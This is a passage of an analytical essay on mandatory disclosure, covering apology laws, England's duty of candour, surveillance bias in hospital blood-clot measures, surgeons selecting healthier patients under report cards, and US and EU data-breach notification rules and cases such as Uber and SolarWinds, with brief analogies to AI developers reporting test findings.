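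*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) used data from a malpractice insurer that included those claims, and its results were more discouraging. Apology laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery. They made little difference for surgeons. This may be because a patient can usually tell when an operation has gone wrong, but may not suspect a missed diagnosis until the doctor apologizes for it. The patient cannot quote the apology in court, but can look for other evidence.

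The data covered a single specialty, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But the result fits the model of Studdert and colleagues. An apology law encourages doctors to reveal errors, but it doesn't require an investigation or an offer of compensation, and it protects the doctor only by keeping the apology out of evidence. Michigan, by contrast, gave the patient answers and money and kept most doctors' names out of the settlement.

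### England's duty of candor

England made disclosure to patients compulsory. In 2013, a public inquiry led by the barrister Robert Francis into appalling care at Stafford Hospital recommended a legal duty of candor. The government imposed one on National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run NHS hospitals, in November 2014 and extended it to other care providers the following April.

The duty applies after a "notifiable safety incident", which is broadly an unintended or unexpected event in a patient's care that has caused, or could cause, death or harm above a set level. The provider must tell the patient or family as soon as reasonably practicable, give a truthful account of what it knows, explain what further inquiries it will make, apologize, and follow up in writing. Under a separate provision of English law, an apology is not by itself an admission of negligence. The statutory duty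 falls on the organization. Doctors and nurses also have a professional duty to be open, and their regulators can discipline them for breaking it.

Enforcement has been light. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals, can prosecute a provider that fails to tell or apologize to a patient, but the maximum fine for that offence is £2,500. Its first such prosecution ended in 2020, when University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust admitted that it had not been open with the family of a woman who died after an endoscopy. The trust paid about £12,500, mostly in legal costs. Such a fine is small compared with the compensation in a serious negligence case, so it gives hospitals little financial reason to disclose.

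The Department of Health and Social Care reviewed the duty and published the responses to its call for evidence in November 2024. Many respondents doubted that providers complied consistently or that staff understood when the duty applied. People with strong views are more likely to answer such a call, so the responses cannot show how often providers comply. But they describe a weakness that American inspectors also found in compulsory reporting. The provider judges whether an event meets the definition, and outsiders seldom learn of the events it leaves out.

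In September 2025 the UK government introduced a bill that would place a wider duty of candor on public authorities and officials and make it a crime for them to seriously mislead the public. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster. Under it, an official who covered up a failing could go to prison, a far stronger deterrent than the £2,500 fine.

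## Hospital performance data: why careful measurement can look like poor care

A hospital that looks harder for the harm it causes will find more of it. This does the hospital little damage while the findings stay in-house or go to a safety organization. But since the 1980s, American governments have also published hospitals' results side by side. A careful hospital can then look worse than a careless one because it detects more of the harm it causes, an effect called surveillance bias. Blood clots provide some of the clearest evidence of this bias.

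### Clots that nobody looks for

Surgical patients can develop clots in the deep veins of the legs, and a clot that breaks loose may block an artery in the lung. Many clots cause no symptoms, so a hospital records them only if it scans the patient. *Surveillance or no surveillance for deep venous thrombosis and outcomes* cites a study of injured patients who had weekly ultrasound scans. Doctors had not suspected 86% of the clots the scans found.

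A measure from the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) counts clots per 1,000 surgical patients. In an invented example, Hospital A and Hospital B each operate on 1,000 people. A's patients develop 20 clots, and A finds a quarter of them. B does more to prevent clots, so its patients develop only 16, but it also scans more and finds three-quarters of them. The published figures are 5 for A and 12 for B, although B's patients are safer.

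*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) looked for this pattern in real data. It combined published scores from 2,838 hospitals with Medicare claims for 954,926 surgical stays at 2,786 hospitals, covering 11 major operations. The quarter of hospitals that scanned least did 32 scans per 1,000 patients and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000. The quarter that scanned most did 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots. The clot rate rose from each quarter to the next.

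Bilimoria and colleagues also ranked hospitals by size, accreditations and participation in quality programmes. The top quarter gave the recommended preventive treatment to more patients than the bottom quarter (95.5% compared with 93.3%), but also recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 compared with 4.8). The difference in treatment is small, at about two percentage points, and following the guidelines is not the same as giving better care. In an editorial reported in MDedge's *VTE rate not accurate measure hospital quality*, Edwin Livingston of the journal JAMA warned that many patients might be getting preventive treatment unlikely to help them, because the guidelines behind the measure overestimated the treatment's benefits.

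The study compares hospitals at a single point in time, so it cannot prove that scanning caused the higher rates. Hospitals with sicker patients might have both more clots and more reason to scan. The clot rates already accounted for differences in patients' health, but critics questioned that adjustment, according to *Association between Hospital Imaging Use and Venous Thromboembolism Events Rates* (Ju, Chung and colleagues, 2014). *Postoperative Venous Thromboembolism Outcomes Measure* (Chung, Ju and colleagues, 2015) said that several studies had by then shown the bias, though Bilimoria was a co-author of that paper too.

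Hospitals that scanned the least found roughly 16 clots per 100 scans, while those that scanned the most found about 8. If the high-scanning hospitals had only been responding to more patients with swollen legs, their scans should have found clots about as often as the other hospitals' scans did. The lower yield suggests that they also scanned patients who gave less cause for suspicion. Real differences in clotting may still explain part of the gap in recorded clot rates, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

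The bias can reduce a hospital's income as well as damage its reputation. AHRQ's clot measure feeds into a composite safety score that Medicare has used in two payment programmes, affecting up to 2% of a hospital's Medicare income, according to The Hospitalist. Any income a hospital loses because it scanned more, rather than because its patients had more clots, is a disclosure penalty in the strict sense. Bilimoria and colleagues warned that such measures might encourage the wrong practices (quoted by Kauffman, in *More Post-Op VTE Imaging Lowers Hospital Quality Measure*), since the easiest way for a hospital to improve its score is to stop looking for clots.

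### Surgeons who chose their patients

New York began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked heart arteries, for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. These figures avoided most surveillance bias because hospitals are much less likely to miss a death than a clot. Both states adjusted the rates for patients' health, but surgeons could still influence their own rates by choosing whom to operate on.

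*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons might turn away the sickest patients even when the state adjusts its figures for patient risk. A surgeon can see that one patient's diabetes is worse than another's, while the state's database may record only that both have diabetes. A mediocre surgeon also has a reason to prefer healthy patients, because almost any surgeon gets good results with them. And surgeons do so few operations that two or three unlucky deaths could put a good surgeon at the bottom of the rankings, a risk that grows with sicker patients.

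To test this, Dranove and colleagues used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 to compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They used patients' hospital spending in the year before admission as a measure of how ill they were. Between 1990 and 1994, this prior spending fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states with report cards and barely changed elsewhere. Among all heart-attack patients, it rose by similar amounts everywhere. The hospitals must therefore have been operating on a healthier selection of patients, since the population as a whole had not become healthier.

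In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons said performance report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

### Why other studies found fewer deaths

Hannan and colleagues in 1994 and Peterson and colleagues in 1998 had studied New York's report card and found large improvements in death rates. Dranove and colleagues found the same when they looked only at patients who had the operation, whose one-year death rate fell by about a percentage point. The researchers therefore disagree about what the lower rate means.

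An invented example shows how the published death rate can fall while more patients die. Of 100 heart patients, 80 are fairly healthy and 20 are very ill. Surgery has a death rate of 2% among the healthier patients and 10% among the very ill, but 15% of the very ill die without it. If surgeons operate on everyone, 3.6 patients die on average, and the published rate is 3.6%. If they turn away the very ill, the published rate falls to 2.0%, but an average of three of the patients they turned away die, so total deaths rise to 4.6.

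To avoid this problem, Dranove and colleagues followed all Medicare patients over 65 admitted to hospital with a heart attack, about 1.77 million people, whether or not they had surgery. Because heart attacks are emergencies, patients nearly always go to the first hospital that can receive them, so surgeons could not choose who was in the group. With the report cards, healthier patients had more bypass operations and slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Among patients who had already been in hospital during the previous year, readmissions for heart failure rose by about two percentage points, on a base of 9.4%, and repeat heart attacks also increased. Their death rate rose significantly in one version of the analysis but not in the other. Hospital spending rose for both groups.

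Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least at first. Their data covered at most four years after publication began, which was too short for weak surgeons to leave the field or for hospitals to retrain. Only New York and Pennsylvania published report cards, so other events in those states could have distorted the results. However, the harm to sicker patients remained when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbours.

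The report cards also had benefits. Teaching hospitals treated a growing share of the most severely ill heart-attack patients, who probably had the most to gain from expert care. The Healthcare Economist blog post *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better quality when states published the scores. It concludes that report cards change behaviour only when the public can see them. If so, keeping scores confidential would protect very ill patients from being turned away but would also remove the pressure on weak hospitals.

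### Repairing the comparison

The table shows the first few steps in making the scores fairer, using the two invented hospitals. It assumes that half of all clots are large, that A finds four of its large clots and B finds seven, and that B's patients are at higher risk.

| What the score counts | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| All clots found | 5 | 12 |
| Large clots found | 4 | 7 |
| Large clots found when both hospitals scan every patient | 10 | 8 |
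| The same, divided by the number expected for such patients (9 for A, 10 for B) | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Comparing hospitals fairly first requires a common definition, so that they all count the same thing. It helps to leave out small clots, because large ones are more likely to cause symptoms and be found without a search. *Risk of Clinically Relevant Venous Thromboembolism in Critically Ill Patients With COVID-19* compared 16 studies in which hospitals had scanned different shares of their patients for lung clots. Hospitals that scanned a larger share found more clots. There was no clear link after clots in the smallest branches of the arteries were excluded, although a comparison of 16 studies could easily miss a weak one.

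A definition also needs a time limit. Salous, Reyad and colleagues (2019) found that 40% of the clots in the 30 days after surgery appeared after the patient had gone home (*A significant proportion of venous thromboembolism events in general surgical patients occurs*). A measure that stops at discharge therefore favours hospitals that send patients home early. For heart surgery, Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on everyone with a given illness instead of only those who had an operation, which would give surgeons less reason to turn patients away.

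A fixed testing protocol makes every hospital search equally hard for clots. Medical trials already use such protocols. *Extended Venous Thromboembolism Prophylaxis After One-Anastomosis Gastric Bypass*, a trial of drugs to prevent clots, scheduled every patient for an ultrasound 15 and 30 days after surgery, with or without symptoms. In ordinary hospitals this would be expensive, and doctors would find many small clots that might have done no harm, then have to decide whether to treat them with drugs that can cause bleeding.

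Risk adjustment accounts for differences between patients. A statistical model uses age, existing illnesses and the type of operation to estimate how many events an average hospital would have had with the same patients. Dividing the actual number by that estimate gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means more events than expected. The model can use only what the records contain, so surgeons could still gain by choosing patients. It also does not correct for how often hospitals scan for clots. Bilimoria and colleagues found the rise from 5.0 to 13.5 clots in rates that were already risk-adjusted.

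Auditors can check whether the records are right. *The role of early venous duplex screening in improving patient safety indicator-12* (Surti, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reviewed surgical patients at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles who had an ultrasound within 48 hours of admission. Of the patients the measure counted as having a clot from their hospital stay, 20.9% already had a deep-vein clot on that early scan, so some had probably arrived with it. Of the counted patients who had planned operations, 8.7% had no confirmed clot. A scan after surgery can only worsen a hospital's score, but a scan on arrival can improve it by proving that a clot was already there.

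Records also omit real clots. *Geriatric Patient Safety Indicators Based on Linked Administrative Health Data* cites a study in which the measure, using an older set of diagnosis codes, detected 65% of them. An auditor can find a clot that a doctor saw and a clerk failed to code, but can't find one if nobody scanned for it.

Where a fixed protocol is impractical, hospitals can publish how often they scan for clots, so that readers can compare hospitals with similar scanning rates. *CDC Grand Rounds*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, similarly recommends collecting data on hospitals' prevention practices along with their clot counts. Dividing clots by scans would not work, because the share of scans that found a clot was half as high at the hospitals that scanned most as at those that scanned least. Hospitals could also improve that score just by scanning people who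 were unlikely to have clots.

### The clot measure since 2013

Bilimoria said in Northwestern Memorial HealthCare's *Study Finds Publicly Reported Hospital Quality Rankings for Blood Clot Rates* (2013) that hospitals' work on preventing clots still needed to be measured and that his team was developing other ways to do so. AHRQ kept the clot measure but changed parts of it.

In March 2015 the measure counted a clot in any deep vein, according to AHRQ's *Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2015). By July 2017 it counted only lung clots and "proximal" leg clots, at the knee or above (AHRQ's *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2017)). This change should have made heavy scanning hurt a hospital's score less. But the code list in AHRQ's *PSI 12 Perioperative Pulmonary Embolism or Deep Vein Thrombosis Rate* (2025) still includes clots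 in an "unspecified" deep vein of the leg, so a small calf clot can count if the hospital's records don't name the vein.

AHRQ's composite safety score also gives clots less weight than it used to. A revision cut their share from 33.8% to 20.4% (Zrelak, Utter and colleagues, *Incorporating harms into the weighting of the revised Agency for Healthcare Research*, 2022). The old weights depended only on how often each complication occurred, and the change was meant to reflect how much each one harms patients. The smaller share also reduces the effect of surveillance bias on a hospital's score, though the paper does not give that as a reason. In 2025 AHRQ added long-standing clots to the measure's list of risk factors (*Patient Safety Indicators (PSI) Log of Coding Updates and Revisions*, 2025).

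AHRQ has improved the definition and the risk adjustment, but the measure still counts clots per 1,000 surgical patients, regardless of how many the hospital scanned. In August 2026 Medicare confirmed that hospitals with the worst records on hospital-acquired conditions may still lose 1% of their payments, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *CMS Fiscal Year 2027 Acute Care Hospital and Long-Term Care Hospital* (2026).

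### Whether patients leave

Report cards offer a rare chance to see how customers respond to bad safety news, because everyone publishes the same kind of figure at the same time. Dranove and colleagues review studies with conflicting results. Mukamel and Mushlin (1998) found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons in New York gained market share. But some surveys, including Schneider and Epstein's 1998 survey of heart-surgery patients, suggest that report cards have little effect on people's decisions.

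Both could be true, because many private insurers and groups of large employers use published death rates to decide which hospitals and doctors to include in their networks. A hospital could therefore lose business by being left out of a network, even if none of its patients had looked up its score.

Market-share figures also do not separate deserved losses, where a hospital's surgeons really are worse, from losses due to chance, sicker patients or more thorough scanning. The survey suggests that fear of losing business may matter more than the actual loss, since most of the surgeons had become more selective about patients despite mixed evidence that patients were choosing surgeons more carefully.

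### When a common duty to publish is fair

A hospital's published rate is roughly its true rate multiplied by the share of events it detects. Hospital B's true clot rate was 0.8 times Hospital A's, but B detected three times as large a share of its clots, so its published rate was 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times A's.

Mandatory uniform disclosure makes both hospitals publish, but it does not remove the threefold difference between them. The penalty then shifts from the hospital that discloses to the one that searches harder. A duty to publish is fair only if everyone searches equally hard, or if each publishes how hard it searched so that readers can allow for the difference. Deaths meet this condition almost automatically, but clots do not, and neither do the flaws that AI developers find with tests they choose themselves.

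Publishing the effort is the weaker of the two solutions, because effort is only a rough guide to detection. The hospitals that scanned most did about five times as many scans as those that scanned least, but recorded fewer than three times as many clots. The number of scans alone is not enough to work out how many clots each group missed.

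## Data breaches: compulsory notification and its costs

Every US state and the European Union usually require a company that loses its customers' personal data to tell them, under its own name. These laws are a form of mandatory uniform disclosure, but unlike hospitals, which appear in report cards alongside their rivals, a company announces a breach alone, when its competitors may have nothing to announce. The duty to disclose therefore does little to stop customers and investors from singling the company out.

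### Notification laws

California passed the first state law of this kind in 2002, and it took effect in July 2003. A company must tell residents when an unauthorized person acquires, or probably acquires, their name together with a sensitive detail such as a Social Security number or a bank account number and its password. The police can ask the company to delay the notice.

The law soon had effects outside California. In early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that sold information about consumers, revealed that criminals posing as legitimate customers had obtained personal records. It first wrote to about 35,000 Californians, because only California required notification. After officials in other states objected, it notified about 110,000 people elsewhere. Most states soon passed their own laws, and in 2018 Alabama became the last of the fifty to do so. There is still no comprehensive federal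 law, according to a September 2026 explainer from CNA.

According to Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, the state laws differ in how likely harm must be before notification is required, in their rules about telling regulators and credit agencies, and in their mix of official enforcement and private lawsuits.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a company must tell the national data-protection authority about a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also tell the people affected, but only if the risk to them is high. The table compares these rules with the rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) introduced for public companies in 2023.

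| | California | GDPR | SEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone acquires unencrypted personal data without authorization | A breach of personal data that may put people at risk | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors |
| Deadline | 30 days since January 2026; previously "without unreasonable delay" | 72 hours for the regulator; "without undue delay" for individuals | Four business days after the company decides that the incident is material |
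| Who is told | The people affected, and the state attorney general if there are more than 500 | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high | Investors, through a public filing |
| Encrypted data | Exempt unless the thief also gets the key | No need to tell individuals if nobody can read the data | No specific exemption |

The exemption for encrypted data works as a safe harbor. If a thief steals a laptop but can't decrypt the customer records on it, the company normally doesn't have to notify the customers. This spares people pointless warnings and gives companies a reason to encrypt. Unlike the FAA's waiver, which rewards pilots for reporting after a mistake, the exemption rewards companies for taking a precaution beforehand, and the public may never hear about the theft.

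Both Californian and European companies decide for themselves whether a breach is reportable, as hospitals do with injuries. The GDPR provides a partial check, because companies must record every breach, including those they don't report, and the regulator can inspect the records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the reporting rule, so that companies would have 96 hours to notify the regulator and would have to do so only for high-risk breaches.

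### The SEC's four-day rule

Notification laws protect the people whose data is lost, but shareholders can also lose money when a company is attacked. Since December 2023, public companies have had to announce a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of a Form 8-K filing. The filing must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the company, as Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains.

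The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, not when the attack happens or is discovered. The company must make that decision without unreasonable delay, but a complicated investigation can legitimately take weeks. The US attorney general can also postpone an announcement that would endanger national security or public safety.

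Some companies at first used Item 1.05 for incidents that were not material, possibly because they feared that the SEC would second-guess them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025). In May 2024 SEC staff suggested that companies announce lesser incidents under Item 8.01, the heading for voluntary news. Of the 41 companies that had disclosed a new incident since April 2024, 26 used Item 8.01 and 15 used Item 1.05, so a count of only the compulsory filings would have left out almost two-thirds of these companies.

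The rule also depends on executives hearing about incidents. Austin, in *Whose data breach is it anyway?*, reports a poll of 200 cybersecurity experts by VikingCloud, a company that sells security services. In the poll, 48% of cybersecurity leaders said they had chosen not to report at least one material incident to their own leadership team within the year. VikingCloud benefits from alarming figures, but if even a fraction of those answers are accurate, some incidents never reach the people who must decide whether to file.

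Banks have led the opposition to the rule. According to LexBlog, a petition to the SEC argued that public announcements conflict with confidential reports meant to protect critical infrastructure and warn other potential victims. It also said that the procedure for delaying an announcement was so narrow and complex that it interfered with investigations, and that companies struggled to tell compulsory from voluntary disclosures. Greenberg Traurig's numbers lend some support to the complaint about confusion. The argument about confidential reports is weaker, because those reports go to officials and other companies, while investors need to know which company was attacked.

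After the SEC asked for comments on its disclosure rules in January 2026, the American Bankers Association and four other associations asked it to rescind Item 1.05. If it refused, they wanted an explicit safe harbor for what companies say in their cybersecurity disclosures (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA, associations offer recommendations for revising SEC cybersecurity disclosures*, 2026). In June, Pape reported that the groups were also asking Congress to keep a law on confidential sharing of threat information (*Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, 2026). Banks evidently object more to public disclosure than to sharing the information confidentially.

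The four-day rule was still in force in September 2026, according to CNA. That month, National Law Review's *A Preview of SEC Fall Rulemaking for Public Companies* listed cybersecurity as a possible subject of a proposal to streamline company disclosures. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), published in late November, describes what appears to be a line-by-line review of the SEC's non-financial reporting rules. SEC chairman Paul Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard. Item 1.05 already uses that standard, so the dispute is mainly about whether companies need a fixed deadline and a special heading.

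None of these laws would usually require an AI developer to disclose a bad test result. CNA notes that a company may have no clear obligation to publish alarming behaviour found in testing if there has been no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors. An alignment finding could still be material to a developer's investors, but the SEC's four-day rule covers only cybersecurity incidents.

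### What a fall in the share price measures

Because breach announcements have dates, researchers can estimate how much they cost shareholders. They use an event study, which compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return they would have expected without it. The difference is called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

The simplest version takes the return of the whole stock market as the expected return. A more refined version adjusts for how much the share has moved with the market in the past. Suppose a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day its company announces a breach, the market falls by 0.5% and the share falls by 2%. The expected return is −0.6%, so the abnormal return is −1.4%. If the company was worth $10 billion before the announcement, its shareholders lost about $140 million more than the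 market's fall explains.

One company's result means little, since other news may have moved its share price that day. Researchers therefore average the abnormal returns of many companies, and often add up returns over several days to capture the effects of leaks before the announcement and slow reactions after it.

In an early study, *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006) found a small but statistically significant fall in companies' market value on the day a breach was announced. The fall grew over the following day, then shrank and lost its statistical significance. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun also found a short-lived fall after companies disclosed a hack for the first time, though the attacks affected the companies' policies for up to five years.

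Kamiya and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms*, found significant losses for shareholders when attackers took consumers' financial information, and little effect otherwise. In those cases, the losses were much larger than the company's direct costs, such as its legal bills. Sales also grew more slowly afterwards at large companies and retailers, so some customers may have left.

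These figures don't isolate the disclosure penalty, because an event study measures the whole loss that investors expect once they hear the news (*L* in the terms used earlier), including deserved costs such as repairing systems and compensating customers. If a breach shows that the company's security was worse than investors had thought, part of the fall only corrects an earlier overpricing of the shares. Still, the small average falls suggest that the penalty for an ordinary breach is modest, unless investors already knew about the breach or expected one.

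### Attacks that companies kept quiet

Most of the earlier studies relied on attacks that companies had disclosed, which may have been milder than those they withheld. The accounting researchers Amir, Levi and Livne looked for withheld attacks and summarize their results in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Their study covered 276 attacks on 156 public companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and an outsider then revealed it.

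| How the attack came to light | Attacks | Abnormal return, day before to three days after | Abnormal return, day before to 30 trading days after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| An outsider revealed an attack the company had withheld | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider revealed it and the company said it was immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | Not given |

Over the longer period, shares fell about five times as far after an outsider exposed a withheld attack as after a company's own announcement. Disclosure itself may not explain the difference, because the researchers think companies withhold their worst attacks. On a severity index from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed attacks 4.32, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 32 companies in the two groups later put a figure on the damage, which averaged 1.81% of their market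 value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones.

Investors may also have been punishing companies for the concealment. After the researchers allowed for the reported damage, shares in companies that had withheld an attack still fell by about 2.3 percentage points more over the shorter period, but this estimate is based on very few companies and is only weakly significant. In another test, they tried to remove the effect of companies' own choices by using the disclosure laws of the state where each one was incorporated. Withholding then appeared to raise the share price by about 20 percentage points, an implausibly large effect. Notification laws also usually depend on where the affected customers live rather than where a company is incorporated, so this was a poor way to isolate the effect.

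The study reasonably separated the 47 withheld attacks from the 86 that outsiders revealed but companies called immaterial, since companies did not have to disclose immaterial attacks. Combining the two groups gives an average three-day return of about −0.34%, almost identical to the figure for disclosed attacks. Exposure by an outsider is therefore not always costly, and the large fall was in the group of attacks that companies had not dismissed as minor.

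Even if withholding caused the whole difference, keeping an attack secret could still save a company money. For a company worth $10 billion, the longer-period averages imply a loss of $72 million after disclosure and $356 million after exposure. Secrecy would therefore lead to a smaller average loss if the chance of exposure were below 72/356, or about 20%. The study could not include companies whose attacks stayed secret.

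Amir, Levi and Livne estimate that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought there was at least a 40% chance that one had happened. The estimate applies Dye's theory that companies stay silent because outsiders are unsure whether they have anything to report. It also assumes a particular spread of losses, and it rises to 69% when losses are measured by the companies' own damage figures instead of share prices. The exact percentage is therefore doubtful, but both estimates suggest that many companies waited until outsiders were already suspicious.

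Target, a US retailer, waited about three weeks in 2013 before announcing that thieves had taken data from about 40 million customers' payment cards. By then, outsiders had found the breach. Other companies learned that hackers had already published the data stolen from them.

The researchers suspect that companies stay silent mainly to avoid lawsuits, which follow an announcement almost automatically. But high-technology companies, which the researchers treated as having a high litigation risk, were the targets of 22% of the disclosed attacks, compared with 9% of the withheld ones. Companies that expect lawsuits may disclose because shareholders would sue over concealment too. High-technology companies may also be quicker to detect an attack.

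Clear legal duties seem to help somewhat. Companies withheld 11.8% of attacks if they were incorporated in a state that required notice to its attorney general, and 19.0% if they were incorporated elsewhere. The first figure represents only six attacks, and incorporation is again a rough guide to which laws applied. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) later found that managers tended to trade on their knowledge of an attack before it was disclosed when they had more discretion over reporting it, but were less likely to do so when state law clearly required a report.

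### Less identity theft

Notification laws are meant mainly to protect the public. People who are warned of a breach can cancel a card or watch for new loans in their name, and companies have more reason to prevent breaches if they must announce them. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used Federal Trade Commission data to test whether identity theft fell after states adopted such laws. States acted in different years, so the researchers could compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one.

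Breach notification laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1% between 2002 and 2009, according to the Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016). Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier version of the research, with data up to 2007, found a fall of only about 2%. The estimate therefore depends considerably on the years studied.

The 6.1% fall is measured against all identity theft, but the laws could affect only part of it. Romanosky and colleagues cite an estimate that company breaches caused up to 35% of the identity thefts whose origin was known. If that share applied to all identity theft, and the laws reduced only theft that resulted from breaches, they would have prevented about 17% (6.1/35) of breach-related theft. The true percentage could be quite different, since most victims may never learn how a thief got their details.

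The study may also have missed part of the benefit. ChoicePoint eventually warned people in states without a law, so California's law helped people in some of the comparison states. A warning may also lead someone to check an account, discover a theft and report it. Reported thefts could then rise even while actual thefts fell, just as a hospital that does more scans seems to have more blood clots.

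*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled". Kesari objects to treating all 50 laws as equivalent, since a law that requires notice to a regulator may work where one that requires only a letter to consumers does not. The Kansas City Fed adds that authorities may need to check that companies comply, and that the contents of the notice may matter. A customer who learns only that "some information" may have been exposed doesn't know whether to cancel a card or change a password.

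### Investigations run by lawyers

Notification laws require companies to tell customers about a breach but seldom to explain in detail how it happened. A company normally hires a forensic firm to work out how the attackers got in. A full written report from that firm would help the company's engineers repair the weakness and might help other companies avoid the same attack, but it would also help customers who were suing the company.

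Companies have responded by putting lawyers in charge of breach investigations. US law protects confidential communications with a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice and, under the work-product doctrine, documents prepared because of expected litigation. A company's outside law firm often hires the forensic firm so that the company can argue that the forensic report was prepared for its legal defence rather than for ordinary security work.

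In 2019, a hacker obtained data on about 106 million people from Capital One, an American bank. The bank already had a contract with the forensic firm Mandiant for help with security incidents, but its lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do much the same work and report to them. Customers sued and demanded Mandiant's report.

In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on its data breach, and a district judge upheld the order the following month. The bank could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if there had been no prospect of a lawsuit. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, had initially paid for the work from a budget for business expenses, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its auditor, all of which counted against it.

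The ruling is a sensible limit on secrecy, because otherwise a company could hide any routine investigation by sending it through a law firm. But it also gives a company that wants to keep its next report out of court reason to hire a forensic firm it hasn't used before, leave out anything that looks like ordinary security advice, and show the report to as few people as possible.

Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed dozens of lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*. They found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to recommend improvements in writing, limited the firms' direct contact with the client, and sometimes asked them not to write a final report. Lawyers also restricted who inside the company could see the findings, and insurers had trouble getting them. The people who had to repair the network could therefore know less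 about the attack than the lawyers did.

Interviews cannot show how common each practice is or how many later breaches it causes, but they do show how a duty to disclose can reduce useful information even if every company obeys it. A company announces a breach on time, the announcement brings lawsuits, and the company's lawyers then keep the explanation of the breach out of writing.

Hospitals face a similar conflict, but the 2005 patient-safety law lets them share their analysis with a safety organization and still keep it from a patient's lawyer. A company that relies on the ordinary legal privileges after a breach may lose them by sharing its analysis too widely. An AI developer could lose them the same way after an incident, when its engineers need a frank account of what the model did and why the safeguards failed.

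### Uber and SolarWinds

Companies and their security chiefs can also face official sanctions, on quite different grounds. In two well-known American cases, Uber's security chief concealed a breach, and the SEC accused SolarWinds of misleadingly describing its security and a major attack.

In November 2016, Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, testified to the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating the company over a 2014 breach. Ten days later, hackers told Uber that they had stolen more data. The theft affected about 57 million passengers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme for rewarding people who find security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. It did not tell the public until November 2017, after a new chief executive had taken over.

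In October 2022 a jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Sullivan was punished for hiding the breach from an agency that was asking about Uber's security, not for disclosing it. If anything, the conviction makes disclosure safer relative to concealment.

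Some security professionals nevertheless took it as a warning about their own jobs. Nick Bradley, a security consultant at IBM, told Austin that personal liability can affect whether people report a breach. He supports such liability but doesn't want security chiefs to become scapegoats. A security chief who might go to prison for hiding a breach has a strong reason to insist on disclosing it. But if colleagues and regulators also blame the chief for the breach itself, the chief has a reason not to look too closely at doubtful evidence of one.

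SolarWinds makes software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In December 2020 it disclosed that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, an attack the US government attributed to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown. It alleged that they had misled investors about the company's defences before the attack, and that the company had described the attack incompletely afterwards.

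Much of the SEC's evidence came from inside SolarWinds, where engineers had described security weaknesses in messages and presentations. In 2018, one engineer called the remote access setup "not very secure". The SEC contrasted these descriptions with a statement on the company's website that described its security much more favourably.

In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about what the company had announced after the attack. He thought those claims relied on hindsight and speculation. He let the claim about the website statement proceed, but the SEC dropped what remained of the suit in November 2025.

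The dismissal gives some reassurance to companies that have to describe an attack before they fully understand it. The surviving claim could have encouraged companies to make more modest promises about security, which would have helped customers. But a company can also narrow the gap between its public statements and its internal records by telling engineers to write less down. SolarWinds and Brown spent two years defending themselves, and the SEC's withdrawal doesn't prevent customers or shareholders from using an engineer's candid presentation in a later lawsuit.

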